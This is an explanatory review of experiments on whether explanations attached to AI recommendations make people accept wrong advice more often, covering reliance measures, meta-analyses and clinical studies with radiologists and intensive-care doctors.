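# AI explanations that raise acceptance of recommendations, right or wrong

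## What is being claimed, and how can it be tested?

Many AI systems advise a person who then makes the decision. For example, a model may flag a scan for a doctor or score a loan application for a lender. A recommendation is the answer or decision that the system proposes. An explanation is anything that comes with the recommendation to show why the system made it, such as highlighted words, a written rationale or a display of the model's reasoning. Researchers in human-computer interaction have run many experiments on explained advice, and in several of them people followed a recommendation more often when it came with an explanation, even when the recommendation was wrong.

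In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. One review opens with praise but ends on a negative note, and the right answer is "negative". The AI system recommended "positive" with only 62.7% confidence. A reader who gets no explanation sees the review, the recommendation and the confidence score. A reader who gets an explanation also sees the admiring first sentence highlighted in the colour of the "positive" button. The highlight is accurate, because that sentence is positive, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the reader may stop there and miss the ending. Or the reader may decide that one sentence is weak support for the recommendation, read on, and press "negative".

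The case for explaining AI recommendations rests on the hope that people will read the stated reasons, trust the recommendation if those reasons make sense, and be wary if they don't. Both reactions are plausible, and only an experiment can show which is more common.

### The standard experiment

The experimenter collects cases with known answers and obtains a recommendation for each, some right and some wrong. The experimenter then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. One group sees only the recommendations, and the other sees the same recommendations for the same cases with explanations. Participants do not know in advance which recommendations are wrong. Since the groups differ only in the explanations, a difference in what they accept is an effect of the explanations.

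*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical experiment. Two hundred people, recruited online, each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and earned 12 cents for every right answer. All of them saw the AI's recommendation, and half also saw the words that had influenced it most. The classifier was generally right about 86% of the time, but the experimenters chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Otherwise each participant would have seen about two wrong recommendations, too few to measure how people respond to them. Participants therefore received much less accurate advice than the classifier normally gives, which matters a good deal for some of the reported results.

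Most of the evidence comes from laypeople. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Of these, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

Explanations come in several kinds. Highlighting usually uses feature importance, a score for how much each part of the input pushed the model towards its answer. LIME, the method behind the highlights in the hotel study, estimates these scores for one prediction at a time. Other systems show similar past cases, an if-then rule, the smallest change to the input that would have altered the answer, or the consequences that the model predicts for each option. Language models can write a rationale in ordinary prose, and some also show a reasoning trace, the intermediate text they write before the final answer. Many explanations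 are post-hoc, meaning that a procedure generates them after the answer. There is no guarantee that these are faithful, meaning that they state what actually produced the answer.

### Two rates and three results

Most of the information in such an experiment is in two percentages, the share of correct recommendations that people follow (acceptance of right advice) and the share of incorrect ones that they follow (acceptance of wrong advice). Following a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and turning down a right one is underreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines the terms this way, and calls reliance appropriate when a person accepts right recommendations and corrects wrong ones.

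An explanation can raise acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in a lending pilot in which 121 participants each decided on twelve loan applications. The AI was right about eight of them. One group saw the model's expected return from each option as an explanation. This group accepted 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% in the group without explanations, and 83.8% of the right ones, compared with roughly 79.8% (calculated from the published accuracies). The pilot was small, and a gap at least this large on wrong recommendations would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the explanations had no effect (p = 0.14), so the result illustrates the pattern but does not establish it.

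An explanation can also raise acceptance of right advice without changing acceptance of wrong advice. People would then be recognising good advice they used to reject, which is a clear benefit.

Finally, people may accept wrong advice less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in a maze experiment, where an explanation made the AI's proposed exit much easier to check than to find unaided. But this is an improvement only if people still accept right advice about as often as before. If they accept both less often, they may have become harder to convince.

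### Telling right from wrong, and saying yes

Acceptance rates therefore depend on both how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones and how readily they accept recommendations in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two factors.

Suppose that each recommendation leaves the reader with an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the reader says yes whenever the impression is strong enough. Right recommendations leave stronger impressions on average. But the impressions overlap, so wherever the reader puts the cut-off, some wrong recommendations pass and some right ones fail. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the average impression from a right recommendation and the average impression from a wrong one, in standard deviations:

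d' = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d' of zero, whether they accept 10% of it or 90%.

Readiness to accept is the place where the reader puts the cut-off, which the theory calls the criterion:

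c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right advice) + z(acceptance of wrong advice)]

A lower c means the reader says yes more easily. The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, a change in the cut-off alone can change d' slightly, so very small changes in d' deserve little weight.

The averages from the lending pilot give a d' of about 0.53 without explanations and 0.43 with the forecasts. Participants who saw the forecasts accepted advice more often and were, if anything, slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

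### Why accuracy can rise when nobody has learned anything

Most experimenters report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 studies, more than any other measure. Accuracy follows directly from the two acceptance rates, provided the choice has only two options. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the bookkeeping: a final decision is right when the person follows a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Then

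accuracy = p × (acceptance of right advice) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong advice)

An explanation leaves p as it was and changes only the two rates. Subtracting accuracy without the explanation from accuracy with it gives

change in accuracy = p × (rise for right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise for wrong advice)

(With three or more options a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose wrongly, so the formula no longer holds exactly.)

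Take an invented explanation that lifts acceptance of right advice from 70% to 80% and acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 53%.

| | Recommendation alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | 70% | 80% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 40% | 53% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.14 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 68.0% | 73.4% |
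| Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 65.0% | 63.5% |

Discrimination hardly changes, but the criterion falls, so people say yes more readily. A team that tests the explanation on an AI that is right in 80% of cases will measure a gain of 5.4 points and may well conclude that the explanation helps people judge the advice. With the same participants and explanation but an AI that is right half the time, another team will measure a loss of 1.5 points. If p is the proportion of cases in which the AI is right, the gains and losses balance when p × 10 = (1 − p) × 13, at p ≈ 0.57.

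This arithmetic weights all mistakes equally. If following a wrong recommendation is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises to about p = 0.80, and the first team's gain almost disappears.

The gain comes from agreeing more often with an adviser that is usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that even people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all become more accurate the more they agree, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right in 70% of cases, each ten-point increase in blind agreement adds four points of accuracy. Anything that made these people agree more often would have the same effect, even if it gave them no information. Jakubik and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants followed recommendations more often when explanations accompanied them, even when the content of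 the explanations was random.

Schoeffer and colleagues also construct a more extreme case. Participants at first follow a random half of the recommendations of a 70%-accurate AI and get half of their decisions right. One explanation lowers agreement to 30%, all of it with correct recommendations. Another raises agreement to 90%, and people then accept every wrong recommendation and override only correct ones. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

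On average, blind agreement can raise a person's accuracy only to the AI's own level. Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, is therefore a stricter test than a gain in accuracy. In the invented example, people given explained advice reach 73.4% accuracy, but the AI scores 80% by itself, so handing the decision to the AI would have been better still.

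Even complementary performance has to be measured over enough cases, because it can occur by luck in a small sample. Suppose someone makes ten decisions with an AI that is right on seven, and follows seven of its recommendations chosen at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI.

### Figures that mislead on their own

Self-reported trust is easy to collect, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis include ratings of trust, confidence or similar attitudes. But trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, while the claim is about what people do with particular recommendations. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but follow it anyway because they lack time. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw highlights switched to right advice more often,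 but the trust ratings did not reflect this difference. They averaged 4.40 on a seven-point scale with highlights and 4.45 without them.

Total agreement, the share of all recommendations that people follow, measures behaviour, but it counts acceptance of right and wrong recommendations together. If someone follows seven out of ten recommendations from an AI that is right on seven, their final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they follow. Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless suggest defining overreliance as total agreement above the AI's accuracy. On that definition, the person who follows 70% of the advice and ends up with 40% accuracy does not overrely, despite having followed every wrong recommendation. Counting case by case whether people accept wrong recommendations avoids this problem.

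A worried user may want to know what share of the answers they accepted were wrong, but that share depends heavily on how often the AI is right. In the invented example without an explanation, 12.5% of accepted answers are wrong if the AI is right in 80% of cases, and 36.4% if it is right in half, even though the participants behave identically in both.

The share of accepted recommendations that are wrong can be a misleading measure of how well people judge an AI's advice, because it also depends on how often the AI is right. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that this share was 33.2% in one group from a study by Liu and colleagues, and 36.1% in the group without explanations from a study of their own. The published breakdown implies that Liu's participants accepted about 85% of right recommendations and 87% of wrong ones, so they could not tell them apart.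 The other group accepted 67% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. Liu's participants still had a slightly lower share of wrong recommendations among those they accepted, because their AI was right more often, 67% of the time against 57%.

### What a first answer adds

The two acceptance rates do not show whether participants relied on the advice. Suppose participants never look at it and, working alone, choose correctly in 70% of the cases where the AI is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. Their answers will match 70% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, the same rates as for the recommendation alone in the invented example.

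Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed a measure that closes this gap, and the hotel-review paper develops it. Participants decide on their own, see the recommendation, then decide again. The measure counts only cases in which the first answer differs from the recommendation. If the two agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement, a limit that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses. The remaining cases yield two figures.

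- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice scores 1 on each. Participants who ignore the AI score 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR. Suppose the explanation in the invented example moves these same participants to 80% and 53%, and that they never abandon an answer on which the AI agrees with them. When the AI is right and they start out wrong, they switch to the right answer in 10 of every 30 cases, so RAIR is 33%. When the AI is wrong and they start out right, they give up the right answer in 13 of every 60 cases and keep it in 47, so RSR is 78%.

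On these figures, accuracy falls if the AI is right half the time, even though the explanation looks selective. It persuades people in 33% of the cases where they should change their minds and in only 22% of those where they should not, but the participants have twice as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. The two percentages don't show how often each situation occurs, which is a reason to report accuracy or the two acceptance rates as well.

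In the hotel-review experiment, RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues infer that the highlights did more than push people towards the AI, because a push alone would also have lowered RSR significantly. But the RSR estimate is too imprecise to support that inference. The reported test statistic implies a margin of about eight points either side of the 2.4-point drop, so the data are compatible with anything from a ten-point fall to a five-point rise. The highlights may have helped people recognise good advice, or they may have made people more likely to accept any advice. People with AI advice were also not significantly more accurate than people alone, so they did not reach complementary performance, the threshold that Schemmer and colleagues set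 for calling reliance appropriate.

A perfect score on both figures is usually out of reach. People can learn to spot some of an AI's errors because they follow a pattern, but others are random and can't be detected from the case at hand. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) therefore compares people's performance with that of someone who made the best possible use of the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation. The gap shows how much people could still gain from using the same information better. Measuring it also requires knowing what the person would have said without the AI.

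But asking for a first answer changes the situation under study. In much real work, people see the recommendation together with the case and never give their own answer first. People who have given a first answer may also cling to it. When Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, they found that participants who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often and were less accurate than those who saw its advice from the start. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis include this step, but only ten of the 22 analyse reliance in the terms Schemmer's group proposed. Another ten measure only over- and underreliance in final decisions, and two assess whether the AI's influence did good or harm. A RAIR of 39% in one paper and an overreliance rate of 39% in another are calculated from different sets of cases, and a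 reader cannot convert one into the other without the participants' first answers.

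## What did the first large experiments find?

By 2020 several research groups had reported that people decide more accurately when an AI system gives them advice with explanations. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these results and found that in all eight, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but the AI would have done better still on its own.

Lai and Tan (2019), for instance, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and showed them a classifier's verdict with the influential words highlighted. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) showed photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content exceeded a threshold. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate house prices with the help of models that displayed the features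 behind their estimates. Bansal and colleagues give these figures for the four studies:

| Task and study | People alone | People with the AI's help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Income (Zhang and colleagues) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Fat content of meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| House prices, average error (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

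When a paper reported several experiments, Bansal and colleagues picked one in which people and the AI performed most similarly, so their choice did not exaggerate the gaps. In Lai and Tan's study, the advice raised workers' accuracy by 23.5 percentage points. Always following the classifier would have raised it by another 12.4.

These gains are measured against people who had no advice. Someone who is barely more accurate than chance will improve by listening to a classifier that is right 87% of the time, with or without highlighted words. Bansal and colleagues add that people who are much less accurate than the AI may contribute nothing, because they may get wrong every case that it gets wrong and so catch none of its mistakes.

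Zhang's group also tested the advice on its own. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists an average accuracy of 70.0% for those participants and 65.5% for those who also saw how much each feature had counted. Only nine people saw the feature scores, so the difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped. Jakubik and colleagues report that, in the house-price study, participants who could see how the model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes than those who saw only its output, probably because they had too much information to take in.

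### Matching the AI to the people

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which the AI and the people were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In pilots, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers then chose 50 reviews of each kind on which their AI was right 84% of the time, and 20 LSAT questions on which it was right 65% of the time.

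The paper gives a total of 1,626 participants, in 17 groups of about 100. (It describes them as recruits, some of whom then failed a screening test, but 17 groups of that size need roughly 1,626 people after screening, so the figure probably counts those who finished.)

On each task one group worked alone. Every other group saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, the model's estimate of its chance of being right. For one of these groups that was all, and it served as the baseline. This is a more demanding comparison than bare advice, because a low score already warns the reader. The remaining groups also saw reasons, which the experimenters chose by one of three strategies:

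- Explain the top answer. The interface highlighted the words that had pushed the model most towards its answer, or, for a law question, showed a short argument for the recommended option.
- Explain the top two answers. The interface also highlighted, in a second colour, the words that favoured the opposite verdict, or showed an argument for the runner-up option. This is a two-sided explanation.
- Adapt to confidence. Participants saw reasons for the top answer when the AI was confident, and for both answers when it was not. For the reviews, the threshold was the median confidence, about 89%, so half of them got each treatment. Seven of the eight wrong recommendations in each set fell into the two-sided half.

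LIME generated the highlights. Participants in an earlier pilot with a simpler model had been confused when the highlights did not seem to match what the model did, so Bansal and colleagues added a group who saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. They found no software that could write reasonable explanations for the law questions, so people wrote all of them. One researcher condensed the preparation book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences, then made up an argument for each of the other options in the same tone and at a similar length. So when the AI recommended a wrong option, participants who saw explanations read a fluent argument for it written by a person.

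The pay discouraged people from just copying the AI. Participants who judged reviews earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Copying every AI answer would have given them a score of 84% and no bonus. On the law questions, the bonuses came at 30%, 50% and 85% correct, so copying earned the second bonus but not the third. Participants who judged reviews were also told after every answer whether they had been right, so they could notice where the AI went wrong.

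### Accuracy barely moved

People who received the AI's advice and a confidence score outscored both unaided people and the AI on all three tasks, a result called complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues detected no further improvement when explanations were added. The averages below, which Schemmer and colleagues collected for their meta-analysis, are approximate.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
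|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Advice and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Plus reasons for the top answer | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| Plus reasons for the top two | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Plus adaptive reasons from software | 88% | 92% | not tested |
| Plus adaptive reasons from people | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

On the beer reviews, accuracy was 0.89 when people saw only the AI's confidence and 0.88 when they also saw reasons for its top answer (p = 0.24). The published spread of scores implies a true effect between a loss of about 2.5 percentage points and a gain of about half a point, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. The differences on the book reviews (p = 0.22) and the law questions (p = 0.64) were not significant either.

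People judging beer and book reviews scored about the same with hand-picked phrases as with highlights from LIME, although they liked the phrases more. Among participants who judged beer reviews, 53% found the hand-picked adaptive explanations useful, compared with 38% for the LIME version. For book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. Bansal and colleagues had not planned these comparisons and did not test them for significance.

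### Right advice, wrong advice and the book reviews

On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw reasons for the top answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, a difference hidden by the flat averages. The paper is known for this result. In the abstract's more general wording, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

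The evidence for that sentence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Bansal and colleagues report no significance test for the split between right and wrong advice. The AI was 84% accurate on 50 beer reviews, so it was wrong on only eight, and it was wrong on seven law questions. Hundreds of people judged these same few items, and a different eight reviews might have given a different result. The law questions also had four options, so participants who scored lower when the AI was wrong may have chosen another wrong answer instead of following the AI.

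The effect went the other way for book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw reasons for its top answer were five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The task had just two options, so they must have accepted wrong advice less often. This exception is missing from the abstract and hardly shows in the overall average. The AI was wrong in only 16% of cases, so a five-point gain on those cases adds less than one point overall.

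Most people working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that the AI's errors therefore looked obvious, and that participants who saw a few of them may have learned to discount its advice, however persuasive the highlights were. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants on the book reviews described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the law questions. One participant wrote that they stopped listening to the AI after two wrong answers.

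This could explain why people relied less on the AI for the book reviews than for the other tasks. It doesn't explain why highlights helped, since the confidence-only group saw the same mistakes and feedback. Perhaps a highlight on an irrelevant phrase made an obvious error look worse, but the experiment did not test that. The conjecture is also hard to reconcile with a later passage of the paper, where Bansal and colleagues say the AI's errors correlated more strongly with human errors on the book reviews than on the other tasks.

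### Showing both sides

Bansal and colleagues hoped that giving people reasons for a second answer would make them reconsider. In the pilot, the loss from wrong advice was smaller when participants saw reasons for both answers. In the main experiment, however, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between two-sided and one-sided explanations on any task.

The adaptive version changed behaviour as intended. When the AI's confidence was low, participants who saw both sides agreed with the AI less often than those who saw only the AI's side. On the beer reviews, the adaptive group did better than the one-sided group when the AI was wrong, and better than the two-sided group when it was right. The effect was smaller on the other tasks, and the adaptive explanations did not raise overall accuracy significantly above the confidence baseline on any task.

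Bansal and colleagues see two obstacles. First, someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer, which is hard on a law question with three options left. Second, a strategy based on the AI's confidence gives no warning when the AI is confidently wrong. In each set of reviews, one wrong recommendation appeared with high confidence and only the arguments in its favour.

### Pooled results on accuracy

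Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. They usually express each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is one percentage point.

Schemmer and colleagues pooled results from nine articles in 2022. People given advice with explanations outscored people working alone by 0.59 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.79), but they outscored people given advice without explanations by only 0.07 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30). This supports Bansal's suspicion about the early studies, because nearly all of the apparent benefit came from the advice rather than the explanations.

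The second estimate rests on only 11 comparisons, two of which tested confidence scores, which Schemmer and colleagues count as explanations. This definition also meant they had to exclude Bansal's experiment, because every group that saw advice also saw confidence scores. Results also varied between experiments, and Schemmer and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Some experiments have found large benefits. For example, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), from ETH Zurich, reports that heatmaps reduced domain experts' median error rate in a manufacturing task to about a fifth of the rate with unexplained advice.

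Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reviewed three times as many articles. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy over advice alone by 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This is statistically significant but amounts to less than a percentage point in the example above. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the fact. The estimated benefit was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk studies, which was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

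Even if a gain of 0.07 or 0.09 is real, explanations may produce it only by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right, without helping them judge its advice.

Other researchers have pooled studies of people working with AI in general, without isolating the effect of explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered over 100 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 on a similar scale. Combinations gained when people were better than the AI at the task and lost when the AI was better, which fits the table of early studies. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents conduct and update as studies appear, finds an average shortfall of 0.35. The complementary performance that all of Bansal's advised groups achieved is therefore not typical,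 and it probably arose partly because the study used an AI about as good as the participants.

### How often has the rise in wrong acceptance appeared again?

Schemmer and colleagues and Haag pool results on accuracy, not on acceptance of wrong advice, so the evidence on Bansal's best-known finding has to come from individual studies. Twelve studies are relevant, including Bansal's own. In six, people who saw explanations accepted more wrong advice or detected fewer errors. In three, explanations made no clear difference, and in the other three, people became better at rejecting wrong advice. This count is not systematic, and for several studies it relies on other researchers' summaries.

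The six include Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiment and Bansal's, with its exception. Jakubik's lending pilot found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose insulin doses in a diabetes scenario. Participants who saw either if-then rules or similar past cases followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw neither, and Jakubik and colleagues note that this included wrong recommendations. Each group that saw explanations had only about 15 people.

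Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested feature-based explanations, examples and a combination of the two with 274 participants. None improved reliance compared with advice alone. The two styles that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. The paper also describes Cabitza and colleagues' reanalysis of four of their own earlier studies, which found that people were more inclined to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one when the advice came with an explanation.

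Other experiments did not clearly show this effect. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) gave people if-then rules with predictions about income and reoffending. Participants followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones, and the rules did not change this. Carton and colleagues (2020) tried three kinds of highlighting on a task about abusive online comments and found no effect on how often people followed the AI. In Schemmer's hotel-review experiment, people who saw highlights kept their own right answers against wrong advice slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of these results is strong evidence that the effect is absent. Alufaisan's experiment, for example, had only 50 people in each group.

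Buçinca's participants were better at spotting the AI's errors when they saw examples of similar meals, although they preferred and trusted rules more. According to Casolin and colleagues, Humer and colleagues also found that examples helped people identify wrong advice in an image task, while feature-based explanations had no significant effect. In the third study, a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

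Schemmer and colleagues count Zhang's study as another case of increased acceptance. But by their own summary, the confidence scores raised trust, and the feature explanations had no effect on it.

Casolin and colleagues describe increased overreliance as the typical finding in this literature. Jakubik and colleagues call the results inconclusive, with a tendency towards overreliance, which fits the count better. The type of explanation does not account for the differences between studies either. Showing examples increased reliance on wrong advice in the experiments by van der Waa and Casolin but reduced it in those by Buçinca and Humer. Haag found no significant difference in accuracy between feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations.

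## Do trained professionals resist a wrong but explained recommendation?

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople recruited online. A doctor can check a bad recommendation against years of training, and might also notice that its explanation is bad.

Wrong advice can lower an expert's accuracy even without an explanation, and an explanation may lower it further. The standard experiment compares the same advice with and without an explanation, so it measures only the explanation's added effect. Measuring the effect of the advice itself requires a comparison with experts who get no advice. The two effects are easy to confuse because some of the most striking studies of misled doctors never varied the explanation.

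### Wrong advice on its own

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested grade they believed came from an AI system. When the suggested grade was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, those rates fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

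These figures compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so they overstate how much a wrong suggestion lowers the accuracy of a radiologist who would otherwise work alone. Part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists is probably there because right suggestions helped them. Neighbouring grades can also be hard to tell apart, so a suggestion may have more influence here than it would on a clear-cut diagnosis. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

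Other groups of clinicians have also often failed to reject wrong AI advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 83.5% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. This gives a d' of about 0.97, which means they could tell good advice from bad to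 some extent. The true acceptance rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Participants also rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale, so some of them evidently accepted advice they doubted.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, while large randomised trials have found benefits in screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Experiments in which the AI is wrong unusually often cannot show whether a tool does more harm than good in a clinic.

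### What an explanation adds

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, is the most direct clinical test. They randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heat map on the chest X-ray. For the biased model, the map highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong.

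Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians performed considerably worse with the biased model, but the heat maps did not add to the harm. Clinicians who saw them did 2.3 points better than those who saw only the biased prediction, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). This is fairly good evidence that heat maps of this kind do not make wrong advice much more harmful to clinicians' performance. There is little sign that clinicians use them to catch errors, as designers of such tools hope they will.

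Nagendran's group asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. For some patients the doctors had no extra information. For others they saw what colleagues had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a display of the features that had most influenced the model's output. The AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 with one. For the vasopressor, the average shift was the same with and without an explanation.

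The explanations had no measurable influence beyond that of the advice itself. But the shifts in dose varied widely (standard deviations of 83 and 60 ml per hour for fluid), so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have moved most doctors as far as they were willing to go, or that a list of features was too crude to persuade anyone. Sepsis also has no agreed right dose, so the study shows how far the doctors moved towards the AI's recommendation but not whether they should have. The same paper describes an earlier experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not help clinicians reject deliberately poor recommendations.

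The group then tested whether doctors look at explanations when the advice is dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), 19 intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin in a simulation suite. They chose their doses, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation at once, and then confirmed or changed their prescription. They looked at the AI screen significantly more often when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704. The researchers conclude that almost all of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself, and that the explanations did not seem to help the doctors.

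That conclusion is shaky. Each explanation drew an average of 75 fixations in safe cases and 94 in unsafe ones, a rise of about a quarter, compared with just over a third for the whole screen. The researchers calculated that their sample was too small to establish a difference of that size. All the physicians also saw explanations, so we can't tell what they would have prescribed without them. As in the prescribing study, how useful physicians said an explanation was had no clear relation to their behavior, measured here by how much they looked at it.

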